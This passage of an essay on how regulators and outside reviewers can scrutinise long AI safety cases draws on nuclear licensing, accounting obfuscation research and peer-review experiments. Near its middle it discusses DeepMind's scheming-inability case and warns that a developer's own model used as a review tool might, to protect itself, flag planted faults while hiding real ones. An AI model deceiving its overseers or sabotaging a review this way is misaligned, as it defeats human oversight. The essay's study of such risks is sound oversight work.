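A registered test plan helps only if a reviewer compares it with the results, asks about the differences and can hold up approval until the developer answers. This suggests strengthening the reviewers rather than changing the document, by giving them more time, more access and the power to send a safety case back.

The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case supports this view, because the reviewers had no power to demand the material they were missing. Nuclear regulators also spend far more time on a case. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to review an application to renew a reactor's licence in under 14,000 staff hours, about twenty times the four person-months spent on the DeepMind review. That target assumes a good application for a plant the agency already knows well.

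The Nimrod inquiry is a reason not to rely on reviewers' powers alone. QinetiQ could have read the reports and withheld its signature, but it signed without reading them.

### Refusing an incomplete case

American reactor applications have to pass a completeness check before the technical review starts. The NRC's *Acceptance Review Process* (2014) gives staff 60 days to decide whether an application covers everything the regulations require, in enough depth. The 2014 revision raised the standard from enough information to "begin" the review to enough to "conduct" it. This matters because a reviewer can begin with an incomplete case, and stopping after months of work is awkward. Oklo's application passed this check with large gaps, and the NRC denied it 22 months after Oklo submitted it.

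Applicants can also ask for a voluntary readiness assessment, ideally at least six months before they submit. Staff then compare a draft with what the final version should contain. The eCFR's *Acceptance and docketing of application for early review of site suitability issues* requires the NRC, when it refuses part of an application for early review of a site, to tell the applicant where that part is deficient. Britain's ONR similarly suggests that inspectors may not want to assess a case without clear top-level claims.

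A completeness check for an AI safety case could take a day. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists what a developer should supply, including the decision the case supports, a model of the system and its surroundings, and the parts the developer considers weakest. The list also covers how long the case stays valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. DeepMind's argument depended on Gemini lacking certain abilities, and the company had commercial reasons to develop some of them because they make a product more useful. A reviewer with the power to reject the case could have returned it on the first day because it did not define "severe harm".

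### Questions that need an answer

During a review, NRC staff send formal requests for additional information. According to NRC's *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021), a request should identify the rule at stake, describe the problem, and specify the information that would resolve it. In one example, an applicant stated that eleven radioactive substances would not contribute to air contamination around a plant's spent fuel. The staff did not understand why this was true of some of them, explained that high levels could expose workers to radiation, and asked for clarification.

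The format also limits reviewers. They should not ask for information they already have or use questions to pursue "zero risk", and they should check whether their wording will lead to a second round of questions. An applicant who does not answer within 30 days, or within another period the NRC sets, risks having the application denied. The NRC can also require written statements under oath.

European drug regulators stop the clock on their 210-day assessment while a company answers their main list of questions, so a slow answer delays the product without using up the reviewers' time. In Britain, ONR sorts its concerns about a new reactor design into queries, observations and issues. It cannot accept a design with an unresolved issue, so the developer can see at once which objections could block approval. METR similarly divides its objections to Anthropic's reports into minor and significant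 ones, but it cannot block a release.

When NRC staff see unpublished records during an audit or hear something in a meeting, they can send the applicant a short request to confirm the information on the official record. Under this practice, Anthropic would have had to confirm in writing the private answers that led METR to withdraw some of its objections, so later reviewers could rely on them.

Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) report in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* that the review of NuScale's reactor design generated more than 4,000 formal questions, and that a typical question takes 60 to 90 days to resolve. Some of the review effort went into arguing about which accidents were "credible", because the rules did not define the term clearly.

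### Stages and deadlines

Staged review lets a regulator object to the basis of a safety case before the applicant has written the parts that depend on it. ONR assesses a new reactor design in three steps, looking for fundamental obstacles in the second and examining the details in the third. American applicants can submit a combined licence application in two parts, up to six months apart. An AI developer could similarly submit its definitions and test plan before a model's training ends, and the results and argument later.

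A staged review needs someone who follows the case from beginning to end. Dave and colleagues note that NRC branches traditionally review chapters in isolation and find it hard to judge a safety argument as a whole. The NRC has recommended mixed teams of specialists for novel designs.

American law and policy now limit how long a review may take, but do not guarantee a minimum. In 2014 the NRC's baseline schedule was 42 months to certify a reactor design and 30 months for a combined licence. Since May 2025 its target for the final safety evaluation of either has been 18 months from acceptance of the application. Under President Trump's order behind the change, such periods are maximums, and the agency must set shorter ones where appropriate. For certain combined licences, Congress also requires a final decision within 25 months of acceptance, as the NRC's *RIS 2026-04* (2026) explains. More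 changes may follow, because in July the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026).

A deadline can protect applicants from needless delay, but it also rewards those who submit more than the staff can read in time. A minimum review period that grows with the size of the submission would remove that reward.

### Paying reviewers and questioning staff

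Nuclear applicants pay to be reviewed but do not choose their reviewers. The NRC recovers nearly all its budget from fees and charged about $318 an hour in 2025, and ONR also bills the industry for its work. British operators must also have their safety cases assessed independently within the company and take advice from a nuclear safety committee.

The American arrangement has become less secure. The NRC now caps the fees for each review and raises a cap only for "applicant failure". When the NRC proposed the caps, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, objected that the agency had no source of funds for work above them. If nobody pays for the extra hours, reviewers have a reason to stop asking questions about the most difficult applications.

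AI developers usually choose their outside reviewers and set the terms. It would be safer if developers paid into a common fund and a public body used it to appoint the reviewers. Without such a body, the contract could at least fix the fee in advance and let the reviewer publish an unfavourable conclusion.

Interviews with staff can reveal what a safety case's writers left out or never knew. The DeepMind reviewers argue that tests of a model must be supplemented with evidence about the company's processes and organisation, as is normal in aviation and nuclear power. An engineer can say whether the oversight described in the case still happens when staff are busy. ONR's inspectors can legally require people to answer questions, whereas METR had to rely on volunteers at Anthropic. Reviewers should choose whom they interview, and start with the people who ran the tests.

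### What current AI rules give a reviewer

European and American rules on frontier AI deal with publication more than with review. The table sets out the main ones.

| Rule | What the developer has to produce | Outside reviewers | Length, format or minimum review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 (voluntary, a way of complying with the EU's AI Act) | A model report for the EU's AI Office | Independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions | A detailed list of contents, but no page limit or minimum time to read it |
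| California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | None required. Large developers say how far outsiders took part | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | None required. A new state office will assess developers | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | Internal safety teams and controls | Outside auditors, hired by 31 December 2026 | Minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |

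The European code gives reviewers the most to work with. A model report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These examples let an official see how a model failed a question instead of relying on the score. The code also requires outside evaluators, but a developer can skip them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any.

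The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, and in some cases up to 15 working days later, so nobody outside the company has to approve it before release. The AI Act allows the European Commission to demand more documents, have independent experts evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw it. But officials would be using these powers against a product that millions of people may already depend on.

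California lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as possible and keep the full text for five years. Outsiders can therefore see that something is missing, much as METR could in Anthropic's pilot report. The state also protects employees who report serious dangers, which could help reviewers who have no right to interview them.

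Of the American measures, only the White House accord commits developers to hiring outside auditors. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do so by the end of the month. The minimum standards for internal controls will follow a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to measure the companies against. The companies will hire their own auditors, so the terms of those contracts matter as much as the deadline.

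### Reading with AI

AI tools could give reviewers more time by searching, summarising and cross-checking documents that no person can read in full. The NRC is trying out a generative AI tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant, and its staff use Microsoft's Copilot to find precedents and compare documents. It also planned to use AI in its acceptance reviews in 2026. The agency's deputy chief AI officer says the technology is shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). A regulator also needs to know whether its staff are finding more or fewer errors, which is harder to measure than speed.

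Environmental agencies could search the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's machine-readable collection of past reviews, but Zapatka and Landau found that records from several important agencies, including the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, are still limited. If a search finds no precedent for an agency's claim, the precedent may be missing from the collection.

It is harder to establish whether AI can find flaws in a safety argument. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 and 2025 write 960 reviews of four published assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified that the safety case for a drug pump gave no evidence for its claim that overdoses had been dealt with. But the models also referred to parts of a case that did not exist, and missed duplicate labels when told to list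 them all, a check that a few lines of ordinary code could do reliably.

The four models gave similar average ratings but hardly agreed on individual cases. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Today's models are much stronger, so these error rates are out of date. The cases were also small, with at most 76 elements, whereas Yu and colleagues mention that an air traffic control case can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents.

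A better model does not solve the scoring problem, because Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case. Human experts may not supply one either. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) studied how two safety experts had rated 171 AI-written objections to two cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's particle collider. One good objection was that the collider case relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect a dangerous loss of the beam.

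The experts scored each objection on what was wrong, where, and why it mattered. They gave the same score for why it mattered to 42 of the 75 cruise control objections, slightly fewer than chance would predict. The comparison with chance is harsh because both experts gave most objections the top mark, but their agreement was no better than moderate on any part of either case. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on the objections where the experts agreed, and it averaged 0.84 out of 1 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. A regulator could use it to sort objections, but because it was trained on the experts' shared judgement, it cannot show which of them was right when they differed.

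To test an AI review tool, an engineer could insert twenty faults into a finished safety case, such as a result from an older model or a claim that another chapter contradicts. Reviewers would then count how many faults the tool found and how often it raised a false alarm. Some of the faults should be deletions of unfavourable results, to show how little any reader can do about missing evidence.

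Even an imperfect tool could save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose a case has 1,500 claims, of which 15 are seriously wrong, and the tool catches 80% of the bad claims while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. It would flag about 86 claims, 12 of them correctly. At 20 minutes each, a person could check the flagged claims in about 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,500. The tool would miss three serious errors, so reviewers should still check every claim that the conclusion depends on themselves.

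### Writing with AI

Developers and their suppliers can use the same technology to write. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that Everstar's AI tool Gordian had turned a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page section of an NRC licence application. This took about one day, whereas a team would normally need four to six weeks.

An expert who checked the result called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The tool cited its sources and pointed out gaps and inconsistencies in them, which a human author working to a deadline might miss. But it had trouble telling a safety limit, which the plant must never exceed, from the plant's normal operating range. A paragraph that confuses the two can still read well, so an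 engineer would have to know the plant to see the mistake.

At 500 words a page, careful reading of 208 pages would take about 29 hours, or four working days. When a team had to spend weeks writing a document that long, the effort discouraged padding. Now an author can produce one faster than anyone can read it, and a revised version the next day. An AI developer could do the same with a safety case, and add plausible supporting arguments for every claim with almost no effort.

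### Whether the two effects cancel

If applicants and reviewers both use AI, the reviewers' tools might absorb the extra volume of documents. Dave and colleagues, who work at two American national laboratories, estimated how AI would change the cost and duration of a reactor review of NuScale's size. Without AI, they estimated that the review would cost $89 million and take 42 months. If the applicant and regulator each used AI separately, it would cost $54 million to $74 million and take 21 months. If their AI agents exchanged questions directly through a shared protocol, it would cost $21 million to $44 million and take 15 months.

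These savings come from a model whose most important inputs, the shares of work that AI could take over, are the researchers' own estimates. The model also assumes that reviewers ask 4,000 questions. If easier drafting doubled the length of applications, reviewers would probably have more to ask, and some of the saving would disappear.

Dave and colleagues also demonstrated the protocol in a mock review. The regulator's agent asked about a monitoring system, and the applicant's agent disclosed that its test reports had not had independent quality checks. The regulator's agent then drafted a formal question for a human to approve. The exchange worked as it should, but the researchers had built both agents, and a real applicant could instruct its agent to answer only what the regulator asked. Staff who approve questions without reading the evidence may also lose the understanding they need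 to judge the answers. The DeepMind reviewers found that doing some of the analysis themselves, though slow, taught them how the case worked.

The two effects are unlikely to cancel, because AI helps readers with some faults much more than with others. A tool can compare every number in 40 reports and find contradictions that ONR's specialists miss when they approve each report separately, but it cannot find a test that the developer never mentioned. Developers will also run the same tools on their drafts and correct whatever the tools flag. The finished cases will have fewer errors, but those that remain will be ones the tools cannot detect, so a clean result will reassure a reviewer less than it used to.

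Reviewers can keep some advantage by not publishing all their checks and by spending the hours they save on interviews and test records. They should also be able to return a safety case just because it is too long. Developers should remove any AI-written passage that their staff cannot explain.

### Checking a case with the developer's own model

The best model for reading a long safety case may be the one the case is about, or another from the same company. Using either creates a conflict that no human reviewer has. If the case argues that the model does not deceive its overseers, a reviewer who asks that model to check the argument has to assume the conclusion. A related model may share the first model's blind spots, because the company trained both in similar ways.

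The developer also controls the service. A reviewer affected by something like the hidden safeguard that Anthropic first planned for Fable 5 would get a poor analysis and have no reason to suspect it. The developer could also learn from reviewers' questions what they were investigating, unless the contract prevented its staff from looking.

A rival's model avoids some of these problems, though it brings its own conflict of interest and may have been trained on similar data. A model that reviewers can download and run on their own computers would keep their questions private, but might be worse at interpreting the documents. Running two unrelated models would help most where they disagree, because a person can check those passages first.

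Reviewers can also insert known faults into a copy of the safety case to check whether the AI tool is working that week and on that subject. A model acting to protect itself might report the planted faults but not the real ones, so the planted faults should resemble mistakes the developer has made. Even then, reviewers should not count the model's failure to find a problem as evidence for the safety case.

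## Whether documents are made hard to read on purpose

The remedy for an unreadable safety case depends partly on why it is unreadable. If engineers write too much out of habit or caution, guidance and a good template may be enough, because the engineers have no reason to resist them. A developer that uses length to hide weak points will hide them in the template too, so reviewers will need the power to reject the document or penalise the developer.

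Readers can't tell from a finished document alone whether it was made hard to read on purpose, because a cautious author and a calculating one could produce the same 300 pages. It is easier to work out what each side gains from the extra length, and to look at fields where researchers have tried to measure intent.

### Who pays for an extra hundred pages

Suppose a developer adds 100 pages of 500 words each to a safety case. A reviewer reading carefully, at 60 words a minute, needs about 14 more hours, and 20 reviewers need about 280 between them. The developer's staff could perhaps condense the 100 pages to ten in a working week. That would save the reviewers about 250 hours, but the developer would pay for the week's work and get none of the saving. AI tools have greatly reduced the work of drafting, but condensing still takes someone who understands the material.

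Charging applicants for reviewers' time shifts only a little of this cost back to them. At the roughly $318 an hour that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charged in 2025, 14 hours of reading costs an applicant about $4,400 per reviewer, while companies spend millions on a reactor application.

The developer also suffers only part of the harm from a flaw that reviewers miss. If reviewers find the flaw before release, the developer pays for the repair and the delay. If they miss it, the developer may face lawsuits and lose customers, but other people may suffer most of the harm. For example, the Nimrod's crew died, while the companies behind its safety case faced public criticism.

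Reviewers are more likely to miss a flaw in a longer safety case, even if nobody intends that. A reviewer who reads 7.2 pages an hour can read 288 pages in 40 hours, which is enough to finish a 250-page case. In a 500-page case, the same reviewer has a 42% chance of not reaching a flaw on a random page. An author who knows about the flaw can raise that chance by moving it to an appendix.

Developers have some incentives to be brief or candid. Each extra page may contain an admission that critics can use, as Anthropic found when readers discovered the hidden safeguard in its 319-page system card. A developer's own managers also rely on the safety case, and a flaw they miss could ruin the company.

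### Information capture

The idea that companies can overwhelm a regulator with information predates most safety cases. In a 1960 report on regulatory agencies to the American president-elect, James Landis described industry's "daily machine-gun like impact" on their staff. In *The Regulation Game* (1978), the economists Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam set out the tactics frankly. A company could choose its facts carefully, withhold others and, if delay would help, "flood the agency with more information than it can absorb". If the agency asked for something damaging that the company could not legally withhold, the company should bury it in irrelevant material. Eads (1979), in *Book Review*, sympathised with the book's approach but called its analysis extremely preliminary.

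The law professor Wendy Wagner developed the idea more fully in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). She uses "information capture" to mean gaining control over a regulator's decision by using far more information than the message requires. Her main example is the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes hundreds of rules a year on pollution and chemicals.

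American law requires an agency to consider every comment on a proposed rule, but it doesn't limit the comments' length or make commenters pay for the time the agency spends reading them. Courts generally hear only objections that a party raised in detail during the comment period, so a careful lawyer files every conceivable objection with full documentation. The agency has to answer the important ones or risk losing in court. In one case, judges called a record of more than 10,000 pages "a sump". As a record grows, groups with little money can no longer afford to read it and drop out, and the agency hears mainly from the industry it regulates.

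Wagner argues that documents can become hard to read even when officials are determined to resist this and no company is trying to manipulate them, because the rules reward excessive length and detail, which benefits parties with more resources. Courts avoid the problem in their own work by limiting the pages, margins and type size of appeal briefs.

Some parties do make documents hard to read on purpose. A corporate lawyer told Cary Coglianese, who was studying litigation and bargaining over EPA rules, about trying to build a persuasive record "to sort of overwhelm the agency". Patrick Schmidt, studying a workplace safety rule, found that the successful parties had planted many grounds for a lawsuit in the record and then used them as leverage. Wagner describes how the tobacco lobby designed the Data Quality Act, which lets anyone file any number of complaints, of any size, about the information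 behind a regulation. These examples show that the tactic exists, but not how common it is.

The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, reviewed 70 comments on five EPA assessments of toxic chemicals. With attachments, the comments came to 2,800 pages, an average of 40 each. Many were redundant, irrelevant or attempts to reopen settled questions, and the group accused industry of "deliberate loading of the record". The files can show redundancy but not necessarily intent to overload the record, because a trade association may repeat itself simply to protect its right to sue.

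Steven Croley, a legal scholar whom Wagner cites as a sceptic, found little or no support for the theory. He argued that when one group gives an agency biased information, its opponents have a chance to rebut it. The Tobin Project, a research organisation that has studied regulatory capture, holds that past claims of capture were often exaggerated and counts public comment among the defences against it. Wagner replies that opponents can rebut only what they have the resources to read. She reports that major newspapers mentioned only about 15% of 90 air pollution standards over two decades, so outside attention is often limited.

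Parts of Wagner's mechanism do not apply to AI safety cases. An outside reviewer such as METR has no legal duty to consider everything a developer sends, and developers do not win arguments with reviewers by threatening to sue. But Croley's safeguard is also weaker, because when a developer shows its evidence to one reviewer in confidence, no opposing group can read it and point out what the reviewer missed.

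### Bad news and hard reading

Accounting researchers have measured obfuscation on a larger scale than anyone studying safety documents. American public companies file annual reports in a common format, and researchers can learn from later profits what managers may have wanted to hide. *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence* (Li, 2008) found that companies with lower earnings wrote longer reports that were harder to read.

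Li measured difficulty with the Fog index, which adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, and multiplies the total by 0.4. A text with 25-word sentences and 23% long words scores 19.2. By convention, a score of 18 or more counts as unreadable. Li's 2006 draft covers 55,719 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004. Their median score was 19.2 and their median length was 23,122 words. Wall Street Journal editorials averaged 15.2.

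The link with earnings was statistically clear but small. A company at the 75th percentile of earnings had a Fog score about 0.05 lower than one at the 25th, the same as cutting an eighth of a word from the average sentence. Companies that made a loss scored 0.16 higher than profitable ones. Their reports were also about 20% longer, after allowing for differences in size, industry and other characteristics. Li considered the difference in length small too, although it would add more than 4,000 words to a report of median length.

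Li found a stronger pattern among profitable companies. Those with harder-to-read reports were less likely to sustain their profits, which fits the suspicion that managers obscure how temporary good results are. The link was stronger in companies whose executives held more unexercised stock options and so had more to gain from a high share price. This is the study's best evidence of motive, but it is indirect. Li acknowledged that the design could not prove causation, since bad news may be harder to explain. Li also found no relation between readability and share returns over the next four years, so it was unclear what managers would gain by writing badly.

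Later work has made the simple reading of these results harder to defend. In a comment on Li's paper, the accounting researcher Bloomfield (2008) compared several explanations for the findings. Siano and Wysocki found that readability scores depend heavily on how many numbers a text contains, and that this largely explains why earlier studies linked the scores to economic outcomes. According to *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, a review of such studies, researchers struggle to separate difficult wording from other kinds of complexity.

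Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, estimated "information" and "obfuscation" parts of the complexity of the language in quarterly earnings calls, in which managers give a presentation and then take analysts' questions. Information asymmetry, the advantage that better-informed investors have over others, tended to be lower when the information part was larger and higher when the obfuscation part was larger. Arnold (2018), summarising the paper for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, reports that the obfuscation part reduced liquidity, the ease of trading a company's shares, by as much as 12%.

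Bushee and colleagues give a good reason not to treat all difficult language as evasion. But their measure of "obfuscation" is a statistical estimate that does not establish what any particular manager intended.

A 2017 study by Scott Asay, Brooke Elliott and Kristina Rennekamp, publicised by the American Accounting Association (2017), suggests that investors rely more on outside information when a company's report is hard to read. They can turn to analysts, news and rival companies, which may partly defeat the purpose of obfuscation. Readers of a safety case for an unreleased AI model have few such alternatives, so obfuscation could work better there than in company reports.

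In 1998 the US Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to write share prospectuses in plain English. Li found that annual reports became easier to read soon afterwards, even though the rules did not directly cover them. After 2002 the reports became harder to read than before the rules, and they grew steadily longer throughout. Li suggested that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened financial reporting in 2002, might be responsible. If so, new legal duties undid the effect of the plain-English guidance without any change in managers' honesty.

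### Warnings that investors missed

Companies usually start from last year's report and repeat most of it. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) tested whether investors notice when the text changes. They compared each annual and quarterly report filed between 1995 and 2014 with the same company's equivalent report a year earlier, and ranked companies by how much the wording had changed.

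Someone who bought shares in the companies whose reports changed least and bet against those whose reports changed most would have earned 0.34% to 0.58% a month more than standard measures of risk predict. Share prices did not react when the reports came out, but fell later, when the bad news emerged in other ways. For changes in the section on risks alone, the gain was 1.88% a month. The paper's abstract gives this figure, but the lower range better describes the overall effect.

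The main example in the working paper by Cohen and colleagues is Baxter International, a medical products company. Its February 2010 report mentioned its Colleague infusion pump far more often than the previous year's report had, and a warning about possible "additional charges" had become one about "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not move when the report came out, but it fell by more than 20% around two New York Times articles in April and May, the second of which reported a recall of the pump.

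Baxter had disclosed the risk, and investors could have found it by comparing two documents. Cohen and colleagues attribute investors' delayed reaction to inattention. The delay was shorter when more investors downloaded both years' reports, and it persisted after allowing for the length of the reports. A missed warning is therefore poor evidence that the author hid it. Readers of AI system cards could miss changes in the same way, because a developer that reuses most of its last card can change one important sentence without drawing attention to it.

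### Innocent reasons for length

Fear of lawsuits can explain much unnecessary text. Investors can sue a company over problems it failed to mention, so companies have strong incentives to include even tiny details (Harvard Magazine, 2019). Cohen and colleagues found that the average annual report was about six times as long in 2014 as in 1995. They also cite Nelson and Pritchard's finding that companies add cautionary language when their risk of being sued rises but do not remove it when the risk falls. Warnings therefore accumulate without anyone deciding that the report should be long.

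Consultants may benefit from long reports without wanting to hide anything. Haddon-Cave's "thud factor" referred to bulk meant to justify an invoice, and a consultant who pads a report for that reason may not know which of its claims is weakest.

Review also makes documents longer. American environmental impact statements grew by an average of 86 pages between draft and final version, largely because agencies printed public comments and their own replies. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about one risk report. If a developer answers each question by adding a paragraph and removes nothing, a careful review will produce a longer document than a careless review.

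Nuclear inspectors have found that copying old text also makes documents hard to read. In a company report, the unchanged passages can make the new ones harder to see. Reusing text that reviewers have already accepted is quick and feels safe, because new wording might attract new questions.

Technical language can also serve its intended readers well. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) found that precise language helped managers and analysts exchange information in earnings calls, where both sides know the subject. A similar passage in a safety case might help specialists but be too hard for anyone else to follow. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* concludes that managers sometimes make company reports more complex to give more precise information and sometimes to hinder investors.

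Excess material that results from these causes should be spread throughout a document, whereas material added as a tactic should be thickest around the weak points. Reviewers could test this by listing favourable and unfavourable results of similar importance, then recording how far a reader must go from the summary to reach each one. If the unfavourable results were consistently harder to reach, the developer would need to explain why. The cause might still be the "good news culture" that ONR describes rather than a plan to conceal anything.

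### AI developers

AI developers have clear reasons to make a flaw hard to find. They write their own risk reports, hold the evidence, compete on release dates and lose money when a review delays a model. But not all of their documents are getting longer. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had only six pages.

Owen and Braeutigam advised companies to bury damaging information that they could not legally withhold. A developer that publishes voluntarily can usually omit such information, which takes less work and gives critics less to find. Selective reporting of tests is therefore a more immediate worry than padding. The incentive to bury results may grow as California, New York and the European Union require more disclosure without limiting length.

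The hidden safeguard in Anthropic's Fable 5 card shows how hard it is to infer intent. Anthropic may have left the safeguard out of the executive summary and launch post to avoid attention, or because it thought the safeguard too minor to include, and the documents fit both explanations. Rohin Shah has given an assurance that Google's persuasion team had not tried to hide anything, which is useful inside testimony, but he works for the company.

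Drafts, internal messages and the people who did the writing would provide better evidence of intent. Wagner cites a lawyer's description of overwhelming an agency, and a 1998 memorandum on the origins of a companion law to the Data Quality Act. For an AI safety case, the equivalent might be an instruction to move a bad result to an appendix, or an internal summary that featured the result more prominently than the public version did.

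Penalising deliberate concealment would require evidence of intent, which reviewers seldom have. A rule allowing them to return a case that is too long or badly organised would not require that evidence. Honest developers would lose some time to editing. The rule would stop dishonest developers from benefiting from padding, but they could still leave out bad results.

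## What length and persuasive wording do to expert readers

A rule that lets reviewers return an overlong safety case is worth having only if length makes experts miss flaws, whether or not the author intended it to. There appears to be no published experiment that varies the length of a safety case and counts the flaws reviewers find. The nearest evidence comes from medicine and software engineering, where researchers have measured how many errors expert readers miss and how far slanted wording changes their judgement.

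### Planted errors in journal articles

The medical journal BMJ tested its own peer reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

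Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers were poor at spotting errors about the context of the study. In a safety case, a comparable error might be testing a system under conditions that do not match how people will use it.

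Journal articles usually run to a few thousand words, so length does not explain these results. Any one reader could miss most of the flaws in even a very short safety case. Journal reviewers usually work unpaid and fit the job around other duties, so METR's staff, who have weeks for a single report, should do better, though nobody has measured by how much.

More reviewers would help, though less than simple arithmetic suggests. If each reviewer had an independent 30% chance of finding an error, three reviewers would all miss it 34% of the time and nine would all miss it 4% of the time. But some errors are harder to see than others, so nine reviewers may all overlook the same one.

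Schroter and colleagues also randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and the training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use reporting checklists probably had little or no effect on how completely authors reported their work. A short course is therefore unlikely to make up for a regulator having too few reviewers.

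### Reading speed

Software teams often inspect code and design documents as a group before using them, and record the defects they find. NASA recommends a range of pages per hour for these inspections. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, compared inspections inside and outside that range. Teams found an average of 13.8 defects per inspection in the 138 inside it and 6.5 in the 489 outside it.

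The difference came from older projects. Among inspections from 1995 onwards, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, although only 23 of those inspections kept to the recommended pace. The figures also come from ordinary project records, in which a team may have slowed down because it could see that a document was bad. Shull and Seaman had not yet separated the teams that read too fast from those that read too slowly.

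Inspectors found more defects per page at the recommended pace than at a faster one, but fewer per hour. A company checking routine software might reasonably prefer the faster pace. For a safety case, where one missed flaw could be catastrophic, finding more defects per page matters more.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, controlled better for differences between people. They analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. Review speed still affected the share of defects removed after they allowed for each developer's ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. An outside reviewer also has to learn the system, so the right pace for a safety case may be quite different.

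The closest evidence on length is a software vendor's study of code review, described in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when they had more code in front of them, and the article recommends reviewing 200 lines at a time, with a maximum of 400. The article's explanation is that a reviewer "doesn't want to spend weeks" and so does a worse job on each file. But the number of defects in each batch was unknown, and the rate may have been lower in large batches because they held more routine code with fewer errors.

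If that explanation is right, length harms a review mainly by using up time. A reviewer with a fixed deadline has to read a longer case faster or leave part of it unread, and a regulator could prevent most of the harm by allowing more days. If attention also declines as reviewers read more, extra days would recover only some of the missed flaws, and the argument itself would have to be shorter to recover the rest. The software records are not enough to tell these explanations apart. NASA's inspections of more than two hours found more defects than shorter ones, 23.6 compared with 7.1, which seems to be evidence against declining attention. But only 36 inspections were that long, and some may have been several meetings recorded as one.

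### Text against diagrams

Many safety engineers draw their arguments as charts, partly to make them easier to follow. Experiments on similar material modestly support this practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019) gave one group threat models with risks marked in text and another group the same models with risks marked with graphical symbols. Both groups understood the models equally well, but the group with symbols spent 23% less time per task.

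In *An experimental evaluation of the understanding of safety compliance*, 16 students worked with safety standards as text and as diagrams. They did 17% better with diagrams, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. In an experiment on security risk assessments, however, 61 professionals extracted information most accurately from tables. Text labels improved their performance with diagrams.

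The participants in these experiments had to understand risk information, not find a fault in a safety argument. A reader could understand every box in a chart and still not notice that one is missing, so Tim Kelly's warning about the "illusion of pictures" remains untested.

Some researchers want to write safety arguments in formal logic so that software can check the reasoning. Patrick Graydon surveyed that literature and doubted that formal logic would clearly improve the arguments or be worth its cost. Formal logic might also leave fewer people able to criticise the arguments, since few engineers and managers can read it.

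### Slanted summaries

Medical researchers use "spin" to mean wording that makes a treatment look better than its results justify. Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested its effect on 300 clinicians who had published trials, run them or reviewed grant applications. They chose published cancer trials that had not found a significant benefit on their main outcome but had spin in the abstract's conclusion. Half the clinicians read an original abstract, and half read a version with the spin removed.

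Clinicians who read the slanted version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 1.35. The width of that range implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the slant raised the average rating by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If one clinician read each version, the one who read the slanted version would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the slant had no effect. An effect this size could change a close decision but would seldom change a clear one.

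The same clinicians also rated the trials with slanted abstracts 0.59 points lower for rigor, and they were more interested in reading the full articles.

Other readers were easier to sway. Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, invented a trial of two drugs for back pain and asked 297 people, 81% of them students, to rate their agreement that one drug was better than the other from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For the same statistically non-significant result, the median answer was 1 with plain wording and 6 with slanted wording.

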